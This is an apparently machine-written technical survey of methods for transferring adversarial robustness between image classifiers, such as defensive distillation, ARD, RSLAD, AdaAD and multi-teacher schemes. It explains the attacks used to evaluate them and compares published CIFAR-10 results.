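# Transferring adversarial robustness between neural networks, across architectures and tasks

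## Adversarial robustness and what transferring it means

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to cause a mistake. Research on it developed around image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Random noise has to be very strong to change an ordinary classifier's prediction. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that for virtually any picture, a specially crafted change too small for a human to notice can change the network's answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

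Training a network on such examples makes it more robust, but it takes a lot of computing time and has to be repeated for every new network. This is the reason for trying to make one network robust and then transfer its robustness to others.

### Attacks and how to measure them

Researchers fix the maximum size of the change in advance. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, applies to a norm of the change, which measures its size. A robustness figure means little unless both the norm and the budget are given. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value in the picture by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets an attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. On CIFAR-10,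 a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, 4/255 in ℓ∞ is common.

Within the budget, the attacker wants the change δ that makes the network's loss L as high as possible, where the loss measures how far the output is from the true label y:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

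Here x is the picture and θ stands for the network's weights. An exact solution is rarely feasible for a large network. But anyone who has the network can compute its input gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each input value and therefore which way to push it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), repeats one small move:

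$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and the projection Π brings any value outside the budget back within it. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps, usually from a random point close to the picture.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to be robust had 87.3% clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the strongest attack within the budget, and a better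 attack can lower it.

Gradient masking can make a network appear robust: its gradients are useless to the attack, but adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Their list of warning signs is still useful: one-step attacks that beat many-step attacks, gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones, and a success rate that doesn't rise when the allowed perturbation grows.

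Masking can also arise by accident. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient close to zero whenever the network is almost certain of the right class, and computer arithmetic then rounds it to exactly zero. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy seemed to keep 79.7% under an improved PGD that used this loss, but its true accuracy under attack was at most 40.2%.

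Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, and Square Attack searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The PGD-20 figures that many transfer studies report therefore deserve some suspicion, especially for methods that change how confident a network is. AutoAttack can still miss changes that would fool a network. Ruling these out requires certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

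### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by looking for the most harmful change to the input, while the defender solves the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights so that even the worst change the attack can find does little harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that this approach depends on masked gradients.

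Adversarial training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much work as a weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reports that a wide residual network took 780 minutes to train on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long, with a 7-step attack. The paper also describes a variant that reuses gradients and reaches similar PGD-20 accuracy in about the time of ordinary training. A method for transferring robustness therefore has to compete with such shortcuts as well as with standard adversarial training.

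Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary networks. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models (ℓ∞, 8/255) whose exact architecture had a known ordinary result, the robust version was on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean images. The most robust model there has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. More computing power alone will not close the gap soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that reaching human performance, near 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

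Two other problems with adversarial training matter for transfer. The first is that small networks sometimes fail to learn from it. Mądry and colleagues found that some ended up predicting the same class for every image. The second is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

An engineer who wants a robust network of a new design therefore has good reason not to train it from scratch. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) argue that companies revise their models constantly, and that standard adversarial training requires repeating the full training computation for every revision.

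### Copying a network and reusing it

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced knowledge distillation, under that name, as a way to transfer what one network has learned to another. A trained teacher network supplies the training targets for a student network. These targets are soft labels, the teacher's full set of class probabilities instead of the single correct label. For example, a teacher shown a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still far larger than the one it gives "carrot". Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises.

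The ratios have little effect on training while the probabilities are nearly zero, so Hinton and colleagues soften them. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each class. The probability of class i at temperature τ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Take logits of 10, 5 and 0. At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%; at τ = 5 they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the student now has something to learn from the lower ranks. Its loss is

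$$\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^\tau(x),\,T^\tau(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S(x),\,y\big)$$

where S is the student, T the teacher, KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are), ℓ the ordinary loss on the true label, and α the weight between the two terms. The factor τ² is there because a higher temperature shrinks the gradients of the soft part by about 1/τ². In Hinton and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when it also matched the soft labels of a large network, which itself made 67.

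This formula does not account for attacks. Adversarial distillation adds them by training the student on adversarial examples. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version in which the student receives the altered picture x + δ and has to reproduce the teacher's soft labels for the clean picture x. An older technique with a similar name, defensive distillation, was meant to produce robustness by distilling an ordinary teacher into a student of the same design, but it only masked the gradients. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an ordinary teacher, the students had 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20, the same as the teacher.

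The other common route keeps part of the trained network. All layers below the final classifier form the feature extractor, and the numbers they produce for a picture are its features, or representation. Linear probing freezes the extractor and trains only a new final layer on top. Full fine-tuning continues to train every layer, and is called adversarial fine-tuning when it uses adversarial examples. Linear probing takes little compute and leaves the robust layers unchanged, but the network may still lose robustness if the new final layer relies on the more fragile features. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) found that robust networks stayed robust when only their last layers were retrained, whereas *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that a new linear classifier, trained on clean pictures, could raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness by even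 more.

### Why robustness might pass on at all

If vulnerability came only from accidents in one network's weights, there would be little reason to expect another network to inherit protection from it. The main argument for a more hopeful view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

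$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is a robust feature if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps the network classify clean pictures, but an attacker can manipulate it to cause mistakes. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

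To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a randomly chosen wrong class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then used the wrong class as its label. To a human, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified ordinary test pictures well, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. The researchers also rebuilt a training set around the features of a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness, even in networks of another architecture. If robustness depends on which features a network relies on, and networks of different designs can rely on the same ones, then a teacher may be able to train a student to use them.

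The account is incomplete, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, because other researchers have built adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges the theory, asking whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are. If they are, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The bugs matter more for transfer, because a student trained to use its teacher's robust features could still have blind spots of its own, and copying the teacher on clean pictures would not necessarily remove them.

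### What kind of transfer

"Transferring robustness" covers two problems. In the first, the task stays the same and the architecture changes, as when a small student network learns CIFAR-10 classification from a large teacher. The student can imitate the teacher's outputs directly because both choose among the same classes. In the second, the task changes, as when engineers adapt a network trained on a source task, such as ImageNet, to a target task with different images and classes. The original network's class probabilities are then of no direct use, and whatever robustness survives must be in the features it learned. Success on one problem is weak evidence that a method will succeed on the other.

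Transferring robustness is different from the "transferability" of adversarial examples, a much older and larger subject that concerns how weaknesses carry over between models. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines transferability as an attack made for one model also fooling another, often one with a different architecture. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) adds that attacks can cross between different learning techniques and between tasks. The two subjects share an explanation, since Ilyas and colleagues attribute transferable attacks to many networks learning the same non-robust features.

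The distinction also affects measurement, because attacks computed on another network can make a student look far more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against a 7-step PGD attack computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the copy had only ordinary training.

Researchers have also tested whether robust networks are better starting points when the goal is ordinary accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) found that robust networks matched or beat standard ones on 12 classification tasks, but accuracy on clean images does not show whether the adapted network resists attack.

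### Three yardsticks

A student's robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of other networks under the same attack and perturbation budget. Comparing it with the teacher's shows how much of the teacher's robustness the student kept. Comparing it with that of an ordinarily trained student shows whether the transfer had any effect, but almost any method beats this baseline because ordinary training usually leaves about 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. The hardest baseline to beat is the same student adversarially trained directly, and this comparison shows whether using a teacher helped.

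Goldblum and colleagues' results show that different comparisons can give different verdicts on transfer. An adversarially trained ResNet18, a mid-sized network, had 44.46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20. MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, reached 38.21% when it learned to copy this teacher on clean images only. That is 86% of the teacher's score, while the same design had 0% robust accuracy with an ordinary teacher. Adversarial distillation from the same ResNet18 brought MobileNetV2 to 50.22%, which shows that a student can be more robust than its teacher and that 38.21% was well short of what the small network could reach.

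Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt training set does worse. When Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on it, the model had 21.8% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% after ordinary training. They still judged this poor compared with an adversarially trained model. At a budget of 1.0, which was used to train the robust source network, its robust accuracy was only 2.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

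Recent work compares distilled students with networks given direct adversarial training. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) calls a robust teacher effective only if its students, averaged over several distillation methods, beat students trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that needs no teacher. Some of the most robust teachers fail that test. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, also report that a more robust teacher often fails to improve the student and can even make it less robust. The comparison stops being relevant only when there is too little data or computing power for direct adversarial training, in which case a student that keeps half its teacher's robustness may still be the best one available.

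## Experiments that copy a robust network's outputs

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) were the first to use distillation against adversarial examples, though they had no robust network to copy. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, they introduced defensive distillation, hoping that soft labels would smooth the network so that its output changed only slowly around each image, leaving an attacker little gradient to follow.

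In defensive distillation, the defender trains a teacher at a high temperature τ, runs it over the training images to collect soft labels, and trains a new network on those labels at the same temperature. The defender then resets the temperature to 1 when putting the new network into use. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the defence cut the success rate of an attack aimed at a chosen wrong class from 95.89% to 0.45%, and on CIFAR-10 from 87.89% to 5.11%. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also reduced the success of a one-step gradient attack. At the best settings, the gradients shrank by a factor of 10^30.

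Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced this suspiciously large factor to the change of temperature between training and use. During training, the network's logits are divided by the temperature τ, so the network learns to make them about τ times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at τ = 100. In use, τ is set to 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. Suppose the logits for three classes are 1000, 500 and 0. At τ = 100 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At τ = 1 the second probability is about 10^-217, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero too.

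The attacker's remedy is to divide the logits by τ again before computing the gradient. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so the rescaled network makes the same decisions as the deployed one, and any input that fools it also fools the deployed network. With this fix and two smaller changes, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached its chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images on a distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels on average. They warn that the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it shows no sign that distillation helped. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks, each using a different measure of how much the image changes, and all three succeeded every time on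 both distilled and undistilled networks.

### Copying a robust teacher on clean images

Defensive distillation used a teacher that was not robust. Goldblum and colleagues tested a robust teacher, still showing the student only unaltered images. They trained students on CIFAR-10 to match the teacher's soft labels at τ = 30, with no true labels in the loss, and attacked them with PGD-20 at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, and the student is always MobileNetV2. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

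| Teacher | Dataset | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 94.75% / 0.0% | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.60% / 21.69% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 59.90% / 28.36% | 25.54% / 1.30% |

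The two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teachers are almost equally robust, yet one student reaches 38.21% robust accuracy and the other only 5.46%. The less robust student, trained on the WideResNet's outputs, is eight points more accurate on clean test images than its teacher, so it cannot have picked up the teacher's general behaviour. A likely reason is that the large teacher fits its training images so closely that its soft labels for them contain little beyond the correct answer, which makes training on them close to ordinary training. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Vaishnavi and colleagues argue more generally that an accurate teacher's outputs resemble the true labels and may therefore give the student little other information.

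Adding true labels to the loss raised students' clean accuracy but made them less robust. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the labels 1% of the weight, the robust accuracy of the student trained to copy the ResNet18 fell from 38.21% to 28.36%. At 5%, its robust accuracy was 9.65%, while its clean accuracy had risen to 91.58%. On CIFAR-100, giving true labels 7% of the weight raised the student's clean accuracy from 25.54% to 76.38% and left it with no robust accuracy.

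Randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which gave the student more of the teacher's outputs to copy, raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%. Adding adversarial examples generated from the teacher raised it by only another 0.12 points. Those examples exploit the teacher's weaknesses, which the student may not share.

### The temperature re-test

As in defensive distillation, these students were trained at a high temperature (τ = 30) and attacked at τ = 1. Vaishnavi and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether this mattered. They adversarially trained two teachers, ResNet18 and VGG11 (an older, plainer design), and distilled each into a larger ResNet50 on clean CIFAR-10 images, again at τ = 30 and without true labels. The attack budget was 1.0 in ℓ2, twice the usual one.

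With the student at temperature 1, Vaishnavi and colleagues saw robustness similar to what Goldblum and colleagues had reported. Much of it disappeared when they set the temperature to 30 for the attack. The VGG11 teacher had 47.67% robust accuracy and its student 20.89%; the ResNet18 teacher had 51.15% and its student 2.83%. These gaps are only approximate because the students faced a somewhat stronger attack (50 steps and ten restarts of the self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack, where the teachers faced PGD-20). Vaishnavi and colleagues concluded that ordinary distillation is not a feasible way to transfer robustness.

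That conclusion is probably too strong for some teacher-student pairs. The re-test used other students, another norm and a larger budget, and did not attack the original MobileNetV2 networks. In their appendix, Goldblum and colleagues also report distilling the robust ResNet18 into MobileNetV2 at several temperatures. The student trained at temperature 1, the same temperature used in the attack, still reached 35.44% under PGD-20. Inflated logits cannot explain that figure, although AutoAttack might have lowered it. Some robustness does seem to transfer from some teachers through clean images. But a figure for a student trained at high temperature and attacked at temperature 1 is weak evidence until someone repeats the attack with rescaled logits.

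### Why matching clean outputs is not enough

A small linear example shows that a student can match its teacher on every clean image while relying on different inputs. Let each image consist of two numbers, x = (s, 0.1s), where s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A linear network outputs w·x and predicts the class from its sign. If the teacher has weights (1, 0) and the student has weights (0, 10), the teacher outputs s and the student outputs 10 × 0.1s, which is also s. Their outputs agree on every clean image, so the distillation loss is zero and provides no gradient to change the student's weights.

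Now let an attacker change each number by up to ε = 0.2. The most that this can move a linear output is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)$$

An allowed perturbation can change the teacher's output by at most 0.2, so its output for a picture of class +1 never drops below 0.8. The student's output can change by as much as 2. For example, changing the picture (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1) takes the student's output from 1 to −1 and leaves the teacher's at 1. The teacher therefore has 100% robust accuracy and the student 0%. Ilyas and colleagues would call the first number in each picture a robust feature and the second a useful but non-robust one.

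More clean pictures of this kind would not help, because any weights with w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1 reproduce the teacher's outputs exactly. If neither weight is negative, such a student withstands the attack only if w₂ is below about 4.4. The solution that training reaches depends on factors outside the loss, such as the starting weights. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, would end near (0.99, 0.10), which is robust. Starting from (0, 10), which is fragile, it would stay there. Clean-image distillation can therefore succeed, as it partly did with the ResNet18 teacher, but its objective does not favour robust solutions over fragile ones.

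### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' answer was to put an attack inside the distillation. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^\tau(x+\delta),\,T^\tau(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S^\tau(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(S^\tau(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

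For each batch of images, the training loop first attacks the current student with PGD, which takes 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 to raise the student's cross-entropy loss on the true label. The loop then takes the teacher's soft labels for the clean images. It can reuse stored labels because the teacher never processes an altered image. The loop then compares the student's output on each altered image with the teacher's output on the clean one and updates the student's weights.

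This objective resolves the ambiguity in the linear example. If squared error measures the mismatch, the worst-case loss for weights w is

$$\big(|w\cdot x-s|+0.2\,(|w_1|+|w_2|)\big)^2$$

The fragile student (0, 10) has a loss of 4, and the teacher's own weights (1, 0) have a loss of 0.04, the lowest possible. The weights (1, 0) would still minimize the loss if the teacher were the fragile network, because the loss depends on the teacher only through its clean outputs. ARD can therefore produce a robust student from a teacher that is not robust.

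With an ordinary ResNet18 as teacher, adversarially robust distillation (ARD) gave a MobileNetV2 student 44.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Using an adversarially trained ResNet18 as teacher raised this to 50.22%, while adversarially training the same student without a teacher gave 46.90%. Most of the student's robustness therefore comes from the adversarial examples in its own training, and the robust teacher's soft labels add 5.61 percentage points over the ordinary teacher's.

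As in ordinary distillation, α sets the balance between the teacher and the true labels. At α = 1, the default, the true label is used only to craft the attack. Goldblum and colleagues varied α with a TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher. Reducing α from 1 to 0.95 raised the student's clean accuracy from 82.63% to 84.70% and lowered its robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28%. At α = 0.70, clean accuracy was 90.57% and robust accuracy was 25.18%. Robustness declined much more slowly than in clean-image distillation, where giving the true labels a 5% weight removed three quarters of it.

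The difference in architecture does not explain why the 50.22% student surpassed its teacher, because distilling ResNet18 into another ResNet18 gave 51.21%. But this teacher was relatively weak. MobileNetV2, with a fifth of the parameters, was more robust than the ResNet18 after direct adversarial training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, adversarially trained a ResNet18 on the same data and measured 51.53% under 20 steps of PGD, seven points above this teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used a stronger teacher, the TRADES WideResNet at 56.61%, the student was six points below it.

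The CIFAR-100 result is better evidence for the method. The WideResNet teacher, which had 28.36% robust accuracy, had passed on almost no robustness through clean images. With ARD at α = 0.93, it produced a MobileNetV2 student with 27.64% robust accuracy, compared with 22.80% for a directly trained MobileNetV2. But ARD requires an attack on every batch, so it took 41 hours on one processor, as long as adversarial training, while clean-image distillation took five.

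### Changing the attack and the target

ARD leaves open what the attacker tries to maximise and which of the teacher's outputs the student should match. Later methods differ mainly in these two choices. Below, x′ is the altered image x + δ.

RSLAD, published in 2021, keeps ARD's target, the teacher's output on the clean image, but removes the true label from the attack. ARD's attack searches for an image that the student misclassifies, which need not be the one where the student's output differs most from the teacher's. RSLAD instead uses PGD to maximise KL(T(x), S(x′)), the divergence between the teacher's output on the clean image and the student's output on the perturbed one. Training then lowers this same divergence.

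Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD) keeps the attack unchanged but varies how much weight the student's training gives to the teacher's outputs. A teacher that is robust to attacks on itself may still misclassify images crafted against the student. IAD therefore uses the teacher's confidence to estimate how reliable the teacher is on each altered image, and gives its outputs less weight when the estimate is low.

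AdaAD uses PGD to search for the altered image x′ on which teacher and student disagree most, maximising KL(T(x′), S(x′)), and trains the student to match the teacher's output on that image. An AdaAD student should therefore change its output where the teacher does, whereas an ARD student should give a constant output throughout the budget. In the linear example, the worst-case disagreement reaches zero only when the student's weights equal the teacher's, so a fragile teacher would produce a fragile student. AdaAD also needs more computation than ARD, since every attack step requires a backward pass through the teacher as well as the student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* describes an approximation that replaces these passes with a single one and makes the attack nearly four times faster.

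IGDM adds a term to a method such as AdaAD. The term compares how the two networks' outputs change between opposite perturbations, T(x + δ) − T(x − δ) for the teacher and S(x + δ) − S(x − δ) for the student. For a small δ, each difference is about twice the gradient of the output multiplied by δ, so matching the differences aligns the two networks' gradients along the direction of the attack without computing the gradients. (Some methods match input gradients directly on clean images, without running an attack.) This helps with the fragile linear student, whose output changes by −4 between the two perturbed pictures when δ = (0, −0.2), while the teacher's does not change.

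Li and colleagues' own method, CGARD, uses two altered versions of each image, one for the student and one for the teacher, both within the budget. Ten steps of gradient ascent change both images jointly to make the student's prediction on its image differ as much as possible from the teacher's prediction on the other. If a step raises the cross-entropy on the true label for the teacher's image above its value for the clean image, the search resets the teacher's image to the clean one. The student then learns to match a mixture of the teacher's outputs on the two images, with 30% of the weight on the output for the teacher's image and 70% on the output for the student's.

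The condition rests on a short argument about margins. Let γ be the teacher's logit for the true class minus its highest logit for any other class. The cross-entropy loss is at least log(1 + e^(−γ)), so a low loss implies a wide margin: a loss of 0.1 means γ is at least 2.25, and a loss of 0.01 means at least 4.6. If no logit can change by more than L times the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation, then overturning the teacher's prediction requires

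$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ge\frac{\gamma}{2L}$$

The search thus looks for places where the teacher's answer is hard to change. This is a reason to try such targets, but the bound applies only to the teacher and does not imply that the student will be more robust.

### The methods compared on one teacher and one student

Each group picks its own teachers, so the most useful comparisons hold the teacher and student fixed. Li and colleagues retrained students with most of these methods, using a WideResNet teacher that has 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher had been trained with Squeeze Training, a form of adversarial training. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* includes a comparison with a larger WideResNet teacher, which has 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations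 of up to 8/255.

| How the student trained | ResNet18, teacher at 54.33% | MobileNetV2, teacher at 54.33% | ResNet18, teacher at 57.71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, no teacher | 48.04% | 45.11% | 40.85% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 47.63% | 46.51% | 46.46% |
| Squeeze Training, no teacher | 50.01% | 47.12% | – |
| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 50.10% | 48.06% | 48.67% |
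| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 49.95% | 52.43% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | – | – | 52.55% |
| CGARD | 52.46% | 50.86% | – |

Figures are comparable only within a column. The results for plain adversarial training of a ResNet18 differ by seven points between the two papers, perhaps because of robust overfitting, which makes the result depend on when training stops. The methods rank in a similar order in each column. ARD and IAD are close together, RSLAD is one to two points higher, and AdaAD beats RSLAD on ResNet18 but not on MobileNetV2.

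The most demanding comparison is with the Squeeze Training row, where Li and colleagues trained the ResNet18 student directly with the teacher's own training method. The student reached 50.01%, exactly what ARD achieved using the teacher. Copying the teacher's training procedure may therefore provide part of the robustness that seems to be inherited from a good teacher. The later methods improve on this baseline, AdaAD by 2.0 points and CGARD by 2.5. On MobileNetV2, ARD already gains 1.6 points over the baseline and CGARD gains 3.7.

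These results also conflict with some of Goldblum and colleagues' early findings. When they crafted ARD's attack with KL divergence instead of cross-entropy, clean accuracy fell and robustness did not improve. When they used the teacher's output on the altered image as the target, clean and robust accuracy both fell. RSLAD and AdaAD rely on these same changes. The discrepancy may come from the different teachers and training schedules, or in AdaAD's case from making both changes together, which trains the student on the images where it disagrees most with its teacher.

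Gaps of less than a point may reflect the choice of random seed. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* repeated its main CIFAR-10 runs with three seeds and found standard deviations of up to 0.6 points under AutoAttack. CGARD's lead over AdaAD on ResNet18 is 0.44 points, and Li and colleagues don't report a standard deviation across seeds. IGDM's lead over AdaAD is 0.12 points with this teacher. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100 with a different teacher, where adding IGDM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 23.15% to 24.81%.

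Li and colleagues removed one part of CGARD at a time, which helps to locate the source of its gain. Choosing the teacher's image first and then attacking the student against that fixed target gave 51.01% robust accuracy, while searching for the teacher's and student's images together gave 52.46%. With the joint search, using either of the two targets alone gave about 51.8%. The joint search therefore contributed more than the mixture of targets, though it lowered clean accuracy from 84.25% to 82.96%.

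### Using more than one teacher

All these students are less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network, and a robust teacher shares that weakness. Multi-teacher methods add a teacher trained only on clean images. In B-MTARD, published in 2024, the student matches the clean teacher on unaltered images and the robust teacher on altered ones:

$$w_{\text{nat}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),\,T_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)+w_{\text{adv}}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),\,T_{\text{robust}}(x')\big)$$

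Here CE is the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities. With fixed weights, the student could learn mostly from one teacher, so B-MTARD adjusts the two weights during training to even out how fast the student learns from each. It also adjusts the teachers' temperatures, giving a higher temperature to a teacher whose probabilities are more concentrated than the student's, which spreads that teacher's probabilities more evenly.

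*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) compared B-MTARD, which uses two teachers, with methods that use a single robust teacher. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD had by far the highest clean accuracy, 89.52%, but only 45.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. ARD had 84.02% clean accuracy and 50.28% under AutoAttack, and RSLAD had 83.40% and 51.49%. Even plain adversarial training was more robust than B-MTARD, with 47.76% under AutoAttack. The second teacher had mostly traded robustness for clean accuracy.

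Their own method builds on information bottleneck distillation (IBD). The information bottleneck is a principle for learning a representation Z of an input X that keeps what is relevant to the label Y and discards the rest:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets how strongly to compress. Both mutual information terms are hard to compute in a deep network, so IBD replaces them with terms it can measure. For relevance, it trains the student to match a robust teacher's soft labels. For compression, it penalizes differences between the teacher's and student's internal features, using learned weights to pair up their layers, so the student copies the teacher's features as well as its outputs.

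Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher in two ways. In double distillation, the clean teacher supplies soft labels for clean images, and the robust teacher supplies everything else. In joint distillation, the student also matches the clean teacher's internal features. They gave the clean part 10% of the weight and the adversarial part 90%, using WideResNet teachers and a ResNet18 variant as the student. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results using the preferred training set-up for each method.

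| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Double distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

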